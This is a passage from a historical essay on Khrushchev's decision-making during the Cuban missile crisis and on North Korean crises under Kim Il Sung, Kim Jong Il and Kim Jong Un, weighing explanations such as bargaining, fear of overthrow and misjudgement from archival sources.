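The officers surveyed 151 areas to find ten launch sites. Some of the best ground was flat, with hills at least 40 metres high on all sides, but their superiors twice rejected the areas they proposed. The first group did not match the General Staff's directive, and Radchenko and Zubok attribute this rejection to planners who did not want to change something their superiors had already approved. The other group lay under an international air route, which was a sensible objection because anti-aircraft missiles near the sites might have hit an airliner. The officers' warning apparently never reached Khrushchev.

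Other plans went wrong for similar reasons. The camouflage nets matched Russian foliage and stood out against Cuban vegetation. The ground and the rain made dugouts impossible, so the troops had to live in tents, which were easy to see from the air. Soviet equipment could not run on Cuba's 60-hertz electricity, and Statsenko complained that somebody should have known this beforehand. Soviet air defences were ready by 1 October, but their crews were not allowed to switch on the radar until the 26th.

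Graham Allison and Philip Zelikow had earlier argued that the missile troops neglected camouflage because their standard procedures had never required it. Statsenko's report counts against this, since his officers knew what they needed and asked for it. Radchenko and Zubok instead blame extreme centralization. A few officers planned the operation in secret, and nobody below them could reopen a question that Biryuzov had supposedly settled.

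But blocked communication cannot be the whole explanation. Khrushchev lacked the measurements, but Mikoyan had made the same point about the palms to him in person in May. Before Khrushchev sent Biryuzov to find out whether the plan was workable, he had made it clear that he wanted it to be. Better sites might not have saved the operation. Statsenko thought no cover story could have hidden so many troops for long.

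Nobody was punished for the mistake, and Khrushchev made Biryuzov chief of the General Staff the following March. Statsenko's report did not blame Biryuzov by name or question the wisdom of the operation. It recommended developing "invisible rays" that could fog the film in American cameras.

### The night of 22 October

The first missiles reached Cuba on 9 September. A U-2 photographed the launch sites on 14 October, and Kennedy saw the pictures two days later. On the 22nd, Moscow learned that he was about to make an important speech, and aides telephoned the Presidium members to summon them to the Kremlin. When Mikoyan asked why, the party secretary Frol Kozlov told him that Kennedy was expected to say something about Cuba (Fursenko 2006, *Night Session of the Presidium of the Central Committee, 22–23 October 1962*).

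The Presidium met at ten in the evening, four hours before Kennedy's speech, and feared that he would announce an invasion. "The tragic thing", Khrushchev said, was that the Americans could attack and "we will respond", which might lead to a large-scale war. *Presidium Protocol 60* (1962), the meeting notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records several options he considered. The Soviets could announce their treaty with Cuba, which he now regretted keeping secret, or pretend that all the weapons belonged to the Cubans. They could also use the tactical (short-range battlefield) nuclear weapons and hold back the strategic missiles.

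Khrushchev began to dictate instructions for General Issa Pliev, the Soviet commander in Cuba. Pliev's forces were not to use nuclear weapons at first, but they could use the tactical ones if the Americans landed from the air. Malinovsky advised waiting until one in the morning, in case the order gave the Americans grounds for using nuclear weapons themselves. Around that time the text of Kennedy's speech arrived, announcing a naval blockade, and the Presidium adjourned until ten.

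The draft order came close to predelegation, which gives subordinates advance authority to fire nuclear weapons. Kramer (1995), in *The "Lessons" of the Cuban Missile Crisis for Warsaw Pact Nuclear Operations*, shows that the military had considered something similar in September. Moscow decided against it both times.

| Date | Orders to Pliev and his request |
|---|---|
| 8 September | Staff officers draft an order letting Pliev use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if he loses contact with Moscow and has no other defence left. Malinovsky does not sign it. |
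| 22 and 25 October | Malinovsky forbids any use of nuclear weapons without Moscow's permission. |
| 26 October | Pliev asks to move warheads closer to the missiles and to prepare tactical missiles for launch. Moscow refuses. |
| 27 October | Malinovsky repeats the ban, listing each type of weapon, and orders work on the missile sites to stop. |
| 28 October | Malinovsky forbids Pliev to use anti-aircraft missiles or fighters against American reconnaissance planes. |

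The wording of the orders grew stricter as the danger rose. Malinovsky (1962), in *Telegram from TROSTNIK (Soviet Defense Minister Rodion Malinovsky) to PAVLOV*, used code names for himself and Pliev, wrote "We categorically confirm", and demanded a receipt. Moscow had to rely on obedience because, as Kramer notes, the warheads had no technical locks, although an officer who wanted to fire without permission would have needed help from men all along the chain of command.

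Pliev's men were also moving faster than Moscow wanted. On the night of 26 October, one regiment drove its strategic warheads about 500 kilometres from the depot to its launch sites, which cut the time it needed to fire from 24 hours to 10. Either Moscow's refusal arrived too late or Pliev did not think it covered those warheads. The next day all 24 R-12 launchers were ready for the first time. Kennedy did not know that most of the warheads were still far from their missiles. Radchenko and Zubok think this was lucky, because knowing it would have strengthened the case of the advisers who wanted to bomb the sites.

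### From the blockade to the bargain

When the Presidium resumed on 23 October, it recalled the ships that were still far from Cuba, including those carrying the R-14 missiles. The *Aleksandrovsk*, with 24 one-megaton warheads for those missiles and 44 smaller ones for cruise missiles, was close enough to reach the nearest Cuban port. Khrushchev let four submarines keep going. For two days he raged at Kennedy in public and private and accused the Americans of "outright piracy".

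By 25 October Khrushchev was ready to bargain. He told the Presidium that the missile sites might have to go in return for an American promise to leave Cuba alone. This was "not capitulation", he said, because if the Soviet Union fired, the Americans would fire back. In a fuller record of the meeting, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962), he joked that Kennedy had slept with a wooden knife. When Mikoyan asked why it was wooden, Khrushchev said a man on his first bear hunt takes one to clean his trousers. He also admitted that "we began and got cold feet". He said the missiles had served their purpose by drawing the world's attention to Cuba and could be brought back later. His colleagues called this "a correct and reasonable tactic", according to the shorter notes, the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962).

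Khrushchev backed down before the most frightening events of the crisis. His letter offering to withdraw the missiles reached Kennedy on 26 October. This timing fits Craig and Radchenko's reading of Khrushchev's conduct over Berlin.

The next day Khrushchev took his last gamble of the week, demanding more because he thought the danger was passing. *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962), in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, records him saying that the Americans had probably given up the idea of attacking, though nobody could guarantee it. If they also closed their bases in Turkey and Pakistan, he said, "we will end up victorious". He dictated a second letter, which left out Pakistan but demanded the removal of the missiles in Turkey, and had Moscow radio broadcast it at five that afternoon to save time. This confused the Americans, who had already received a different offer, and prolonged the crisis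 by a day.

### Events nobody in Moscow had ordered

He was wrong about that. In Cuba it was still the morning of 27 October, and an anti-aircraft battery shot down a U-2 on the orders of senior Soviet officers there, killing the pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. The officers' rules allowed them to fire only at attacking planes. Khrushchev thought at first that Castro had given the order. Malinovsky reported to him that the officers had wanted to stop the Americans from photographing Soviet bases, and did not suggest that they might have started a war.

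The same day, another U-2 on its way to collect air samples in the Arctic got lost and flew into Soviet airspace. In the Atlantic, American ships were hunting submarine B-59, one of the four that Khrushchev had let continue, and dropping small explosive charges to make it surface. The Americans did not know that each of the four carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, a radio-intelligence officer on board, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered the crew to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Vasily Arkhipov, the flotilla's chief of staff, helped calm him. Other veterans have disputed this, so how close B-59 came to firing remains uncertain, but Khrushchev had no way of influencing what happened on board.

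Early on October 27, Castro sent Khrushchev a letter urging him to launch a nuclear strike on the United States if it invaded Cuba. "What is it—a temporary madness or the absence of brains?" Khrushchev fumed three days later, in a dictation that Radchenko and Zubok quote. Castro had apparently believed that the Soviet Union would risk its own destruction for Cuba, and the secret deployment of nuclear missiles might well have given him that impression. Before the crisis, according to Kramer, Khrushchev had seriously considered giving Castro command of some of the Soviet forces on the island, including short-range missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. If he had, Castro, who was ready for nuclear war, might have been the one to decide whether to use those missiles.

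Blanton (2022), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60*, calls 27 October the most dangerous day of the crisis and argues that it persuaded Kennedy and Khrushchev to make a deal. The journalist Michael Dobbs thinks the real danger came from events neither leader could fully control. Both are right about that day, but most of those events were possible only because of choices Khrushchev had made. He had put the anti-aircraft crews in Cuba and the submarines nearby, and had given Castro grounds for confidence. The stray plane in the Arctic was an American mistake, and was so dangerous only because both sides were already prepared for war.

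Kennedy later put the odds of nuclear war at one in three, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, put them at one in a hundred. The five percent that Khrushchev had quoted over Berlin lies between the two.

### Withdrawal

On the evening of 27 October, the president's brother Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would promise not to invade Cuba and would also remove its missiles from Turkey if Moscow kept that part of the deal secret. *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962), the Wilson Center Digital Archive's notes of the next day's meeting, opens with Khrushchev saying that he had ordered a retaliatory strike if the Americans attacked, and that "We agree to dismantle the missile installations." Dobrynin's report appears only later. If the notes follow the order of business, Khrushchev had decided to withdraw the missiles before his colleagues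 discussed the concession on Turkey.

Khrushchev dictated the letter to Kennedy during the meeting, and Moscow radio broadcast it that day. In it he agreed to "dismantle the arms, which you describe as offensive, and crate and return them", as quoted in Washington Monthly's *The Cuban Missile Crisis, Revisited*. Statsenko's men had taken the launch sites apart by 31 October, and the last missiles left Cuba on 9 November. On 20 November, Malinovsky told Pliev to send home the 98 tactical nuclear weapons as well, which had the range to hit an invading American army.

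### Who decided

Khrushchev's dominance helped lead him into the crisis and later helped him end it. He proposed the missiles, cut off Mikoyan's objections and had a signed plan within four days. He also relied heavily on his own judgement of the Americans. Blanton notes that he seldom consulted the KGB about the United States and preferred to question visiting Americans, including the poet Robert Frost.

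When Khrushchev changed his mind, no faction in the Presidium defended the missiles. They had been his idea, so nobody else stood to lose much by giving them up. He dictated one offer on 25 October, a different one on the 27th and an agreement to withdraw the missiles on the 28th, and his colleagues approved each within hours. A leader who needed a coalition might have found it harder to send the missiles, but also harder to withdraw them once generals or party rivals had backed the deployment.

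The commentary on the Presidium notes in the Wilson Center Digital Archive stresses that Khrushchev needed two meetings over four days in May to get approval for the deployment, and takes this as a sign that his colleagues were uneasy. But the staff officers needed those days to write the plan, and the Presidium approved it unanimously as soon as they had finished.

The meeting of 22 October is better evidence for their view. Khrushchev was drafting an order that would have allowed Pliev to use tactical nuclear weapons, and Malinovsky persuaded him to wait. Perhaps Khrushchev would have changed his mind anyway, and Malinovsky may only have wanted to see Kennedy's speech first. Still, if Kennedy had announced an invasion, an order sent early that night could have led to nuclear war.

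Khrushchev also cared what his colleagues thought. On 25 October he told them twice that he was not giving in out of weakness. Radchenko and Zubok show that he was eager for the Americans to confirm an "agreement" on Turkey, because the word would help him present the retreat to his inner circle as an exchange. The Presidium influenced how he described his decisions more than it influenced the decisions themselves, with the important exception of the pause on the first night.

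### Khrushchev's removal, October 1964

Khrushchev's colleagues removed him two years later. On 12 October 1964 they called him back from a holiday on the Black Sea, and over the next two days they attacked his record in the Presidium. Dmitry Polyansky, a Presidium member responsible for agriculture, had helped prepare a long list of charges in case he resisted.

Most of the case against Khrushchev concerned the economy and the way he ran the country. Growth had slowed, and after the bad harvest of 1963 the government had spent gold on foreign grain. He had split the party's local organizations into separate branches for industry and farming, which infuriated the regional secretaries, many of whom sat on the Central Committee. He made decisions alone, insulted people and promoted a cult of himself.

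Polyansky's draft also attacked Khrushchev's foreign policy. It said that the Berlin ultimatum had not frightened the Americans and that the Soviet Union had lost prestige when it backed down. It charged that Khrushchev had brought the world to the edge of nuclear war over Cuba and then accepted humiliating terms, including American inspection of Soviet ships. Alexander Shelepin, a former head of the KGB, also raised Berlin and Cuba in the Presidium.

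Khrushchev did not fight his removal, and Leonid Brezhnev took over the party. Polyansky's list stayed in the files. Mikhail Suslov, who presented the case against Khrushchev to the Central Committee on 14 October, spoke mostly about agriculture, the reorganizations and Khrushchev's behaviour, and barely mentioned Cuba. The timing also points to domestic causes, since the plotters acted almost two years after the missile crisis but only one year after the failed harvest.

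Berlin and Cuba probably made it easier for Khrushchev's colleagues to conclude that he was reckless. The secrecy of the deal on Turkey hurt him because he could not show what he had gained. Blanton wonders whether he might have stayed in power had he held out another day or two for a public exchange. But his accusers had reason to say little about Cuba in front of the Central Committee, because Brezhnev, Suslov and Polyansky had all approved the missiles in May 1962. Ivanov listed Polyansky among those who spoke on the day of the approval.

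## North Korean brinkmanship under three Kims

The Kims have a much longer record of crises than Mao or Khrushchev. Khrushchev lost office two years after the Cuban missile crisis. Kim Il Sung seized an American ship in 1968 and shot down an American plane the next year, and he ruled until he died in 1994. His son and grandson went on provoking the United States and South Korea.

Many observers see the same sequence in each North Korean crisis. North Korea attacks something, tests a weapon or sets a deadline, and blames its enemies. Foreign governments send ships or threaten sanctions. Then somebody offers to talk, and the crisis ends with a concession to Pyongyang or at least a pause. AsiaGlobal Online says that North Korea began using provocations to open negotiations only around 1999, as it developed nuclear weapons. *North Korea's Provocation and Escalation Calculus* (Gause 2015) finds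 pauses and ways out as far back as Kim Il Sung, and reports that intelligence analysts came to believe Kim Jong Il would not escalate far without a way out ready.

The sequence is hard to disprove when stated this loosely, because any crisis that doesn't end in war ends in some kind of pause. In a stricter version, Pyongyang wanted something from its opponents, raised the danger to get it, and stopped when it had gotten enough. Several of the best-known crises do not fit that version.

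### The Pueblo and the EC-121, 1968 to 1969

Military incidents in Korea rose from 42 in 1965 to 286 in the first half of 1967, according to Lerner's *New Romanian Evidence on the Blue House Raid and the USS Pueblo*. On 21 January 1968, thirty-one North Korean commandos tried to kill South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, at his residence in Seoul. Two days later, North Korean boats attacked the USS *Pueblo*, a slow American spy ship, in international waters, killing one man and capturing the other 82. The North Koreans tortured the crew and held them for eleven months.

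The attack surprised Kim's allies as much as it did the Americans. On 31 January he asked Moscow to send all available help if the United States attacked. Brezhnev replied that their treaty was defensive, as Radchenko recounts in *We will fight them to the last man*. Kim refused to go to Moscow for consultations, but he toned down his rhetoric and told the Soviet ambassador on 1 March that he was against "military hysteria".

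He made no such concession to the Americans. His foreign minister, Pak Seong-cheol, told the Soviet ambassador that the Americans would not get the crew back unless they signed a confession, and that they would get corpses if they went to war. In December an American general signed a letter admitting to spying and apologising for it, after saying aloud that the letter was untrue. James Leonard, a State Department official, had proposed this arrangement, according to the Wilson Center's *The Pueblo Hostage Crisis*. North Korea released the crew and kept the ship, which is now a tourist attraction.

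The ending fits the sequence, but the beginning does not, because Pyongyang had not been asking for an apology before it had prisoners to exchange for one. Soviet officials complained that the seizure gave the United States an excuse to strengthen its forces in the region, and the Wilson Center's *A Reckless Act* argues that it damaged North Korea's reputation in the Third World. Gause counts 145 South Korean soldiers, 25 civilians and 17 American soldiers killed in all the clashes of 1968.

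On 15 April 1969, Kim's birthday, North Korean forces shot down an American EC-121 reconnaissance plane about 40 miles off the coast, killing all 31 men on board. The next day the Soviet ambassador asked Pak whether he understood the danger. Pak answered that if North Korea tolerated one intruder, two planes would come tomorrow, then four or five, and that the Americans would start a war as soon as they saw weakness. By his reasoning, a firm rebuff made war less likely. The Wilson Center's *The EC-121 Shoot Down and North Korea's Coercive Theory of Victory*, which publishes the Soviet record, adds that Pak and his deputy had concluded from the *Pueblo* incident that the United States would not retaliate.

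They were right about that. President Nixon considered bombing one or more North Korean airfields, but his generals warned that a limited strike might start a wider war. He sent two aircraft carriers and resumed the flights with fighter escorts, and North Korea did not attack them. Pyongyang had made no demand, and Washington gave it nothing but did not retaliate.

The North Koreans had grown more confident that such attacks were safe, but the Americans were deciding that any future response should be a heavy one. *How Do You Solve A Problem Like Korea?* (Wampler, 2010) describes about two dozen military plans that the Pentagon developed in the months after the attack. One, FREEDOM DROP, provided for nuclear strikes with weapons of 0.2 to 70 kilotons. Kissinger judged that if North Korea did something similar again, Nixon would either do nothing or choose an option near the "extreme end of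 possibilities".

### The tree at Panmunjom, 1976

On 18 August 1976, American and South Korean soldiers went to prune a tree in the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, the one part of the border where guards from both sides mixed. North Korean guards told them to stop, and in the fight that followed the guards killed two American officers and wounded several other American and South Korean soldiers. The United Nations Command's *Letter dated 19 August 1976* (1976) reported to the Security Council that the guards had beaten the two officers to death.

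The United States sent two squadrons of warplanes and six warships. On 21 August its soldiers cut the tree down while bombers flew nearby, and the North Koreans did not interfere. Within hours Washington received a message from Kim calling it "regretful that an incident occurred". American officials first said that this was no apology (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. rejects North Korean 'apology'*), but soon called it a positive step (NZPA-Reuter, *U.S. softens stand on Korean killings*).

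Kim gave his own version that October to East Germany's defence minister, Heinz Hoffmann, whose *Report on a Stay of a GDR Military Delegation in the DPRK* (1976) includes a record of the conversation. Kim said that an American had thrown an axe first and that President Ford had staged the incident to win re-election. He said he had expressed regret but conceded nothing on reparations, and that the Americans had then dropped their demands. He admitted that he had not known whether they would attack. He had kept the country's workers on alert for fourteen days, which hurt production.

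The story about Ford is not believable, but Kim may well have been telling the truth when he said the fight surprised him. Gause groups the killings with other provocations from the years when Kim Jong Il was establishing himself as heir. But they can be explained without a plan, as the result of a quarrel between armed men who had been taught to hate each other. The usual roles were also reversed, with the United States making the show of force and Kim making the concession.

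### The first nuclear crisis, 1993 to 1994

Kim Il Sung's last crisis fits the strict version best. In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bans most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. In 1992 it told the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance, that it had separated 90 grams of plutonium. By late 1993 American intelligence put the figure at about 12 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs. The Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.-North Korean Nuclear and Missile Diplomacy, 1985-2022* (2022) gives both numbers.

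When the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded special inspections in February 1993, North Korea refused. In March, it gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June, just before the notice ran out, it suspended the withdrawal in return for a US promise not to threaten or attack it. That agreement lasted until May 1994, when North Korea began unloading fuel from its reactor at Yongbyon without inspectors present. The spent fuel contained plutonium that North Korea could extract for weapons.

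By June the Pentagon had a plan to destroy the nuclear plants, and the American embassy in Seoul was planning to evacuate thousands of people, according to The Diplomat (2025). General Gary Luck, the American commander in South Korea, told President Clinton to keep two figures in mind: "One million killed and one trillion spent," according to Mosettig's *20 years later, commemorating a war averted* (2014). A South Korean official warned the American defence secretary, William Perry, that another war would wipe out his country, according to a record from the National Security Archive.

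Former president Jimmy Carter then went to Pyongyang on his own initiative, with Clinton's reluctant permission. Perry was briefing Clinton on the war plan when Carter telephoned, according to the Washington Examiner's *History lesson*. Carter said Kim would let the inspectors stay if the Americans kept talking. Some officials in the room thought the offer was not enough, but Carter was about to announce it on CNN.

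Kim died in July, and his son's government signed the Agreed Framework in October. North Korea froze its plutonium programme and promised to dismantle it eventually. In exchange it would receive annual shipments of fuel oil and two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making bomb material. The crisis had caused no deaths, and Pyongyang had obtained aid, a security assurance and direct talks with the United States. Robert Gallucci, the chief American negotiator, thought a relationship with the United States had been Pyongyang's real aim all along.

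Even so, Kim had let the danger go further than he could control. He could decide when to stop unloading fuel, but not whether Clinton would order an air strike first. Evacuating Americans as a precaution would also have been dangerous, because North Korean generals could have taken it as a sign that an attack was coming.

### Kim Jong Il: withdrawal, a test and two attacks

Kim Jong Il kept the plutonium freeze for eight years and bargained openly over his missiles. In July 2000, his negotiators asked for $1 billion a year to stop exporting them. When Secretary of State Madeleine Albright visited that autumn, Kim promised to end the missile programmes and accept verification, her spokesman recalled in The Cipher Brief. He offered more if Clinton would come to see him. Lower-level North Korean officials did not confirm these terms, and Clinton did not make the trip.

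The freeze collapsed in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, another route to a bomb. Washington stopped the oil shipments and Pyongyang expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993.

Talks followed in August, joined by China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, and in 2005 North Korea pledged to abandon its nuclear weapons. But North Korea had gained no new reactors or oil by leaving the treaty. It had gained time to extract plutonium, which it probably wanted more than a deal. Nobody died, although the stakes were high, since American forces were preparing to invade Iraq and President Bush had called North Korea part of an "axis of evil". On 2 March 2003, North Korean fighters closed in on an American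 reconnaissance plane over the sea, but this time they let it go.

The nuclear test of 9 October 2006 fits the strict version better. A year earlier the US Treasury had acted against a bank in Macau that held about $25 million of North Korean money, and Pyongyang had been demanding the money back. The test yielded less than a kiloton, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. Three months later American diplomats met the North Koreans in Berlin, and in February 2007 the six governments in the nuclear talks agreed that North Korea would receive fuel oil in exchange for closing its nuclear complex at Yongbyon. North Korea got its money back and shut the reactor there that summer. The talks broke down in 2009 over verification and a rocket launch.

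The two attacks of 2010 are much harder to explain as bargaining. On 26 March, an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan*, killing 46 sailors. Investigators from several countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo had caused it, but Pyongyang denied this. A government that denies an attack can't easily ask for something in return for not repeating it. On 23 November, North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong during a South Korean firing exercise nearby, killing two marines and two civilians. It was the first such attack on South Korean territory since the Korean War, according to the US-Korea Institute.

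Neither attack brought North Korea a visible concession. South Korea had cut most trade after the *Cheonan* sinking, and after Yeonpyeong it adopted a policy of harsher retaliation. On 20 December, South Korea held the firing exercise again. North Korea had threatened a deadlier response than the first, but it did not respond, saying the exercise was not worth reacting to.

### Kim Jong Un: threats, summits and the break with Seoul

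Kim Jong Un was in his late twenties when he took over, and he soon made louder threats than his father had. In early 2013, after his first nuclear test brought new sanctions, his government threatened nuclear strikes on the United States. It also withdrew the roughly 50,000 North Koreans who worked for South Korean firms at Kaesong, an industrial park just north of the border. It moved missiles to the east coast but didn't launch them, and nobody died. By the time Kaesong reopened in September, North Korea had lost several months of wages for no obvious gain.

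In August 2015, landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers on patrol, and South Korea responded by broadcasting propaganda across the border through loudspeakers for the first time in eleven years. The two sides exchanged artillery fire, but no one was killed. Kim Jong Un put his front-line troops on a war footing and gave Seoul 48 hours to turn the loudspeakers off. The two sides agreed to talk before the deadline passed, and after more than forty hours of negotiation they reached an agreement on 25 August. North Korea expressed regret for the soldiers' injuries without admitting that it had laid the mines, and South Korea switched off the loudspeakers.

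Few crises match the strict sequence so closely, and the demand was small. But the loudspeakers were South Korea's response to the mines, so Kim had only removed a problem that his own side had created.

The stakes were much higher in 2017. North Korea tested missiles that could reach the American mainland and what it called a hydrogen bomb, and President Trump threatened "fire and fury like the world has never seen", according to Global Zero's *The North Korea Engagement Tracker*. In August, the North Korean army announced a plan to fire four missiles into the sea 30 to 40 kilometres from Guam, an American island with large military bases. Kim Jong Un inspected the plan and said he would watch the Americans a little longer. On 15 September he fired a missile over Japan that flew 3,700 kilometres, far enough to reach Guam but in another direction.

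Kim Jong Un turned to diplomacy in January 2018. He sent a team to the Winter Olympics in South Korea, then met South Korea's president in April and Trump in Singapore in June. Trump suspended joint exercises with South Korea, and Kim stopped testing nuclear weapons and long-range missiles. Neither his father nor his grandfather had met a sitting American president. Kim may have planned the threats of 2017 to get such a meeting, or he may have started talking simply because he had finished the tests he most needed. He was calling his arsenal "complete" by then, and the timing fits both explanations.

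In Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close Yongbyon if the main sanctions ended. Trump wanted more, and they parted without an agreement. Kim then gave Washington until the end of the year to make a better offer. By the deadline, Washington had not made one and Kim had not tested a long-range missile. In June 2020 his government blew up the empty office it had shared with South Korea in Kaesong, and a week later he shelved further military moves.

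Kim has shown less interest in the last part of the sequence since he declared South Korea a separate and hostile state at the end of 2023. On 21 September 2026, a landmine wounded three South Korean soldiers in the border zone. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that investigators found the mine was North Korean-made. Pyongyang had expressed regret after a mine wounded South Korean soldiers in 2015, but this time it sent the Security Council a denial. It tested more missiles in October, and South Korea's military called one launch a protest against the South's own test of a hypersonic weapon.

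South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, told parliament on 11 November that such launches were a "kind of signal" that the North was open to talks (Jooheon Kim, 2026, *North Korean 'shows of force' are a 'signal' to South*). Twelve days later, amid a lack of progress with the North, President Lee Jae Myung nominated someone to replace him (Kim and Park, 2026, *Lee Jae Myung names new unification, foreign ministers amid North Korea deadlock*).

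Kim's sister, Kim Yo Jong, had seemed less interested in talks than Chung's reading suggested. According to *North Korea's Kim Yo Jong says talks with US are possible* (Park, 2026), she said on 4 November that talks with the United States were possible but not necessary. She also rejected an American accusation that North Korea had stolen $6.36 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. If the accusation is true, that one theft brought in more than the estimated $4.6 billion cost of the two reactors promised in 1994. North Korea also has a treaty with Russia that *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (Han, 2026) calls a de facto military alliance. A ruler with other sources of money and protection has less reason to bargain with Washington, even if he tests weapons.

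Later in November, Kim Jong Un said that his country did not seek regional dominance and was arming in self-defence, according to The Korea Herald's *N. Korea's Kim says Pyongyang seeks no regional dominance* (2026).

### Was it bargaining?

Many scholars think the Kims were bargaining from weakness. A poor country that cannot win a war or offer much in trade can still offer restraint in exchange for concessions. Michishita (2010), in *North Korea's Military-Diplomatic Campaigns, 1966-2008*, argues that Pyongyang used force consistently and deliberately over four decades to support its diplomacy. Private conversations also support this view, since leaders who expected a deal would have reason to show flexibility. According to the National Committee on North Korea's *The U.S., North Korea, and Nuclear Diplomacy*, North Korean leaders indicated in 1992, 2000 and 2018 that they could accept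 American troops staying in Korea, though they denounced the troops' presence in public.

Bargaining better explains how the crises ended than why they began. In 1994, 2007 and 2015 Pyongyang stopped once it had gained something. But it made no demand before it attacked the *Pueblo*, the EC-121 or the *Cheonan*. Pak's argument about intruding planes, that small acts of violence deter large ones, fits those attacks better. By that reasoning, an attack could succeed without negotiation afterwards.

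Radchenko goes further and argues that Kim Il Sung was not bluffing about fighting to the end, because he believed only a visible readiness for a suicidal war would prevent one. The documents behind this view mostly record what North Koreans told Soviet diplomats, and the North Koreans had good reason to sound resolute to an ally who was trying to restrain them. Kim did moderate his language when Brezhnev refused to back him.

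### Iraq, Libya and the fear of overthrow

Another explanation is that the Kims want nuclear weapons to avoid the fate of Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme under pressure in the 1990s, but American forces overthrew Saddam in 2003, and an Iraqi court later had him hanged. Gaddafi gave up his programme in December 2003. In 2011 rebels killed him after NATO bombed his forces. The Wilson Center's *Nuclear Weapons in International Politics* argues that such rulers now have a personal interest in keeping their nuclear ambitions.

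North Korean officials have said much the same. In April 2003 the foreign ministry said the war in Iraq showed that disarmament through inspections invited an attack. In March 2011, as NATO bombed Libya, the ministry called the Libyan deal a way of disarming a country before invading it. When Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, proposed the "Libya model" for North Korea in 2018, Pyongyang's angry reaction nearly prevented the Singapore summit.

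The fates of Iraq and Libya cannot have caused North Korea's decision to seek a bomb. It was separating plutonium by 1989 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty two months before the invasion of Iraq. It also promised to disarm in 2005, after Saddam's fall, although it may not have meant it. Iraq and Libya probably made the Kims much less willing to give up the bomb, and they gave North Korean diplomats an argument that foreigners found hard to answer.

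Fear of overthrow also explains the Kims' nuclear weapons better than it explains their attacks. Sinking a warship does not obviously make an invasion less likely, unless one shares Pak's view. Lankov (2009), in *North Korea in Transition*, argues that the nuclear programme serves diplomacy and propaganda as well as deterrence, and that the regime is very unlikely to give it up. These other uses make the programme harder to bargain away, because a security guarantee would replace only the deterrence.

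### Politics at home

By the time of the *Pueblo* crisis, power shortages had closed North Korean factories, and the government had extended its Seven-Year Plan to ten years. According to 38 North's *Remembering the Pueblo* (2018), Czech diplomats in Pyongyang thought the war scare helped distract people and silence criticism. Gause finds that provocations became more frequent and intense after power struggles and during successions. A wave of attacks in the late 1960s overlapped with a purge of the Kapsan faction. After Kim Jong Il emerged publicly as heir in 1980, North Korean agents killed 21 people with a bomb in Burma in 1983 and blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987.

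The Yeonpyeong attack fits this idea well. Kim Jong Un had appeared publicly as his father's heir two months earlier. The day before the shelling, he and his father visited a fish farm near the artillery bases, according to Pacific Forum. State media later praised Kim Jong Un as an artillery expert.

But the theory is too flexible. North Korea sank a South Korean patrol boat in January 1967, before that spring's purge, and the airliner bombing came seven years after the announcement it has been linked to. Some scholars expect attacks when the leadership is unstable and wants to rally support, while others expect them when it feels secure enough to take risks, so together the two views fit an attack in almost any year. The Heritage Foundation's *The Cheonan* also points out that North Korea has made similar attacks with no succession under way.

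The theory has failed a fair test at least once. After Kim Jong Un had his uncle Jang Song-taek executed in December 2013, South Korea's defence minister warned of a provocation in early 2014. North Korea launched some short-range missiles but did not carry out the violent attack that people feared. Observers then expected a nuclear test in April, around Kim Il Sung's birthday, but none took place.

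### Luck and misjudgement

The Kims' record of avoiding war is less reassuring than it looks. Take ten crises from the *Pueblo* to 2017, counting the two attacks of 2010 separately and treating the treaty withdrawal of 2003 as part of the dispute that led to the 2006 test. If each had carried a one-in-ten chance of war, the chance of getting through all ten would still have been

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

or about 35 percent. A ruler who had run risks that large could easily have reached the end without a war and decided that he was good at this.

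The evidence from 1969 suggests that the North Koreans took American restraint over the *Pueblo* as a guide to the future, and nothing that happened after they shot down the EC-121 corrected them. The Kims misjudged their opponents in smaller ways too. Kim Jong Un, for example, travelled for more than two days by train to the Hanoi summit and came home without a deal. But in each of these crises the regime avoided or abandoned the step most likely to bring a large war. It did not fight over the tree in 1976, shell Yeonpyeong again in December 2010 or fire missiles near Guam in 2017. Misjudgement explains some of the risks the Kims took, but they don't seem to have been indifferent to war.

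### What the archives might settle

Each explanation predicts something different about what officials said to one another before a crisis, so internal records would help more than further public statements.

| Explanation | What internal records should contain |
|---|---|
| Bargaining from weakness | A concession named before the attack or test, and a plan for stopping |
| Fear of overthrow | Assessments of invasion plans, with Iraq and Libya raised in decisions about keeping the weapons |
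| Legitimacy and succession | Concern about officers, party rivals or the heir's standing, with little discussion of foreign demands |
| Misjudgement | Confident predictions of a mild response, followed by surprise, or local officers acting without orders |

More than one could be true of the same crisis, but the records would at least show which worries came first.

Historians have nothing from any of the Kims comparable to Khrushchev's joke about the wooden knife or the letters Mao wrote to his generals in the middle of the night. North Korean officials discussed the downing of the EC-121 with the Soviet ambassador a day later, but it is still unclear whether Kim Il Sung personally ordered the attack.

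Historians depend instead on reports from allied embassies, whose staff often knew very little. On 7 February 1968 the Romanian embassy reported that North Korea had returned the bodies of two *Pueblo* crewmen the day before. Only one had died, and North Korea returned his body in December. Jong-Dae Shin, who studied the Romanian telegrams alongside Lerner, thinks Kim may have seized the ship partly to repair his alliance with China, but says a firm answer will have to wait for the North Korean archives. Historians have even less evidence about Kim Jong Il and Kim Jong Un, because most of the embassy files they use come from communist governments that fell around 1990.

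## Arsenals, doctrines and the authority to launch

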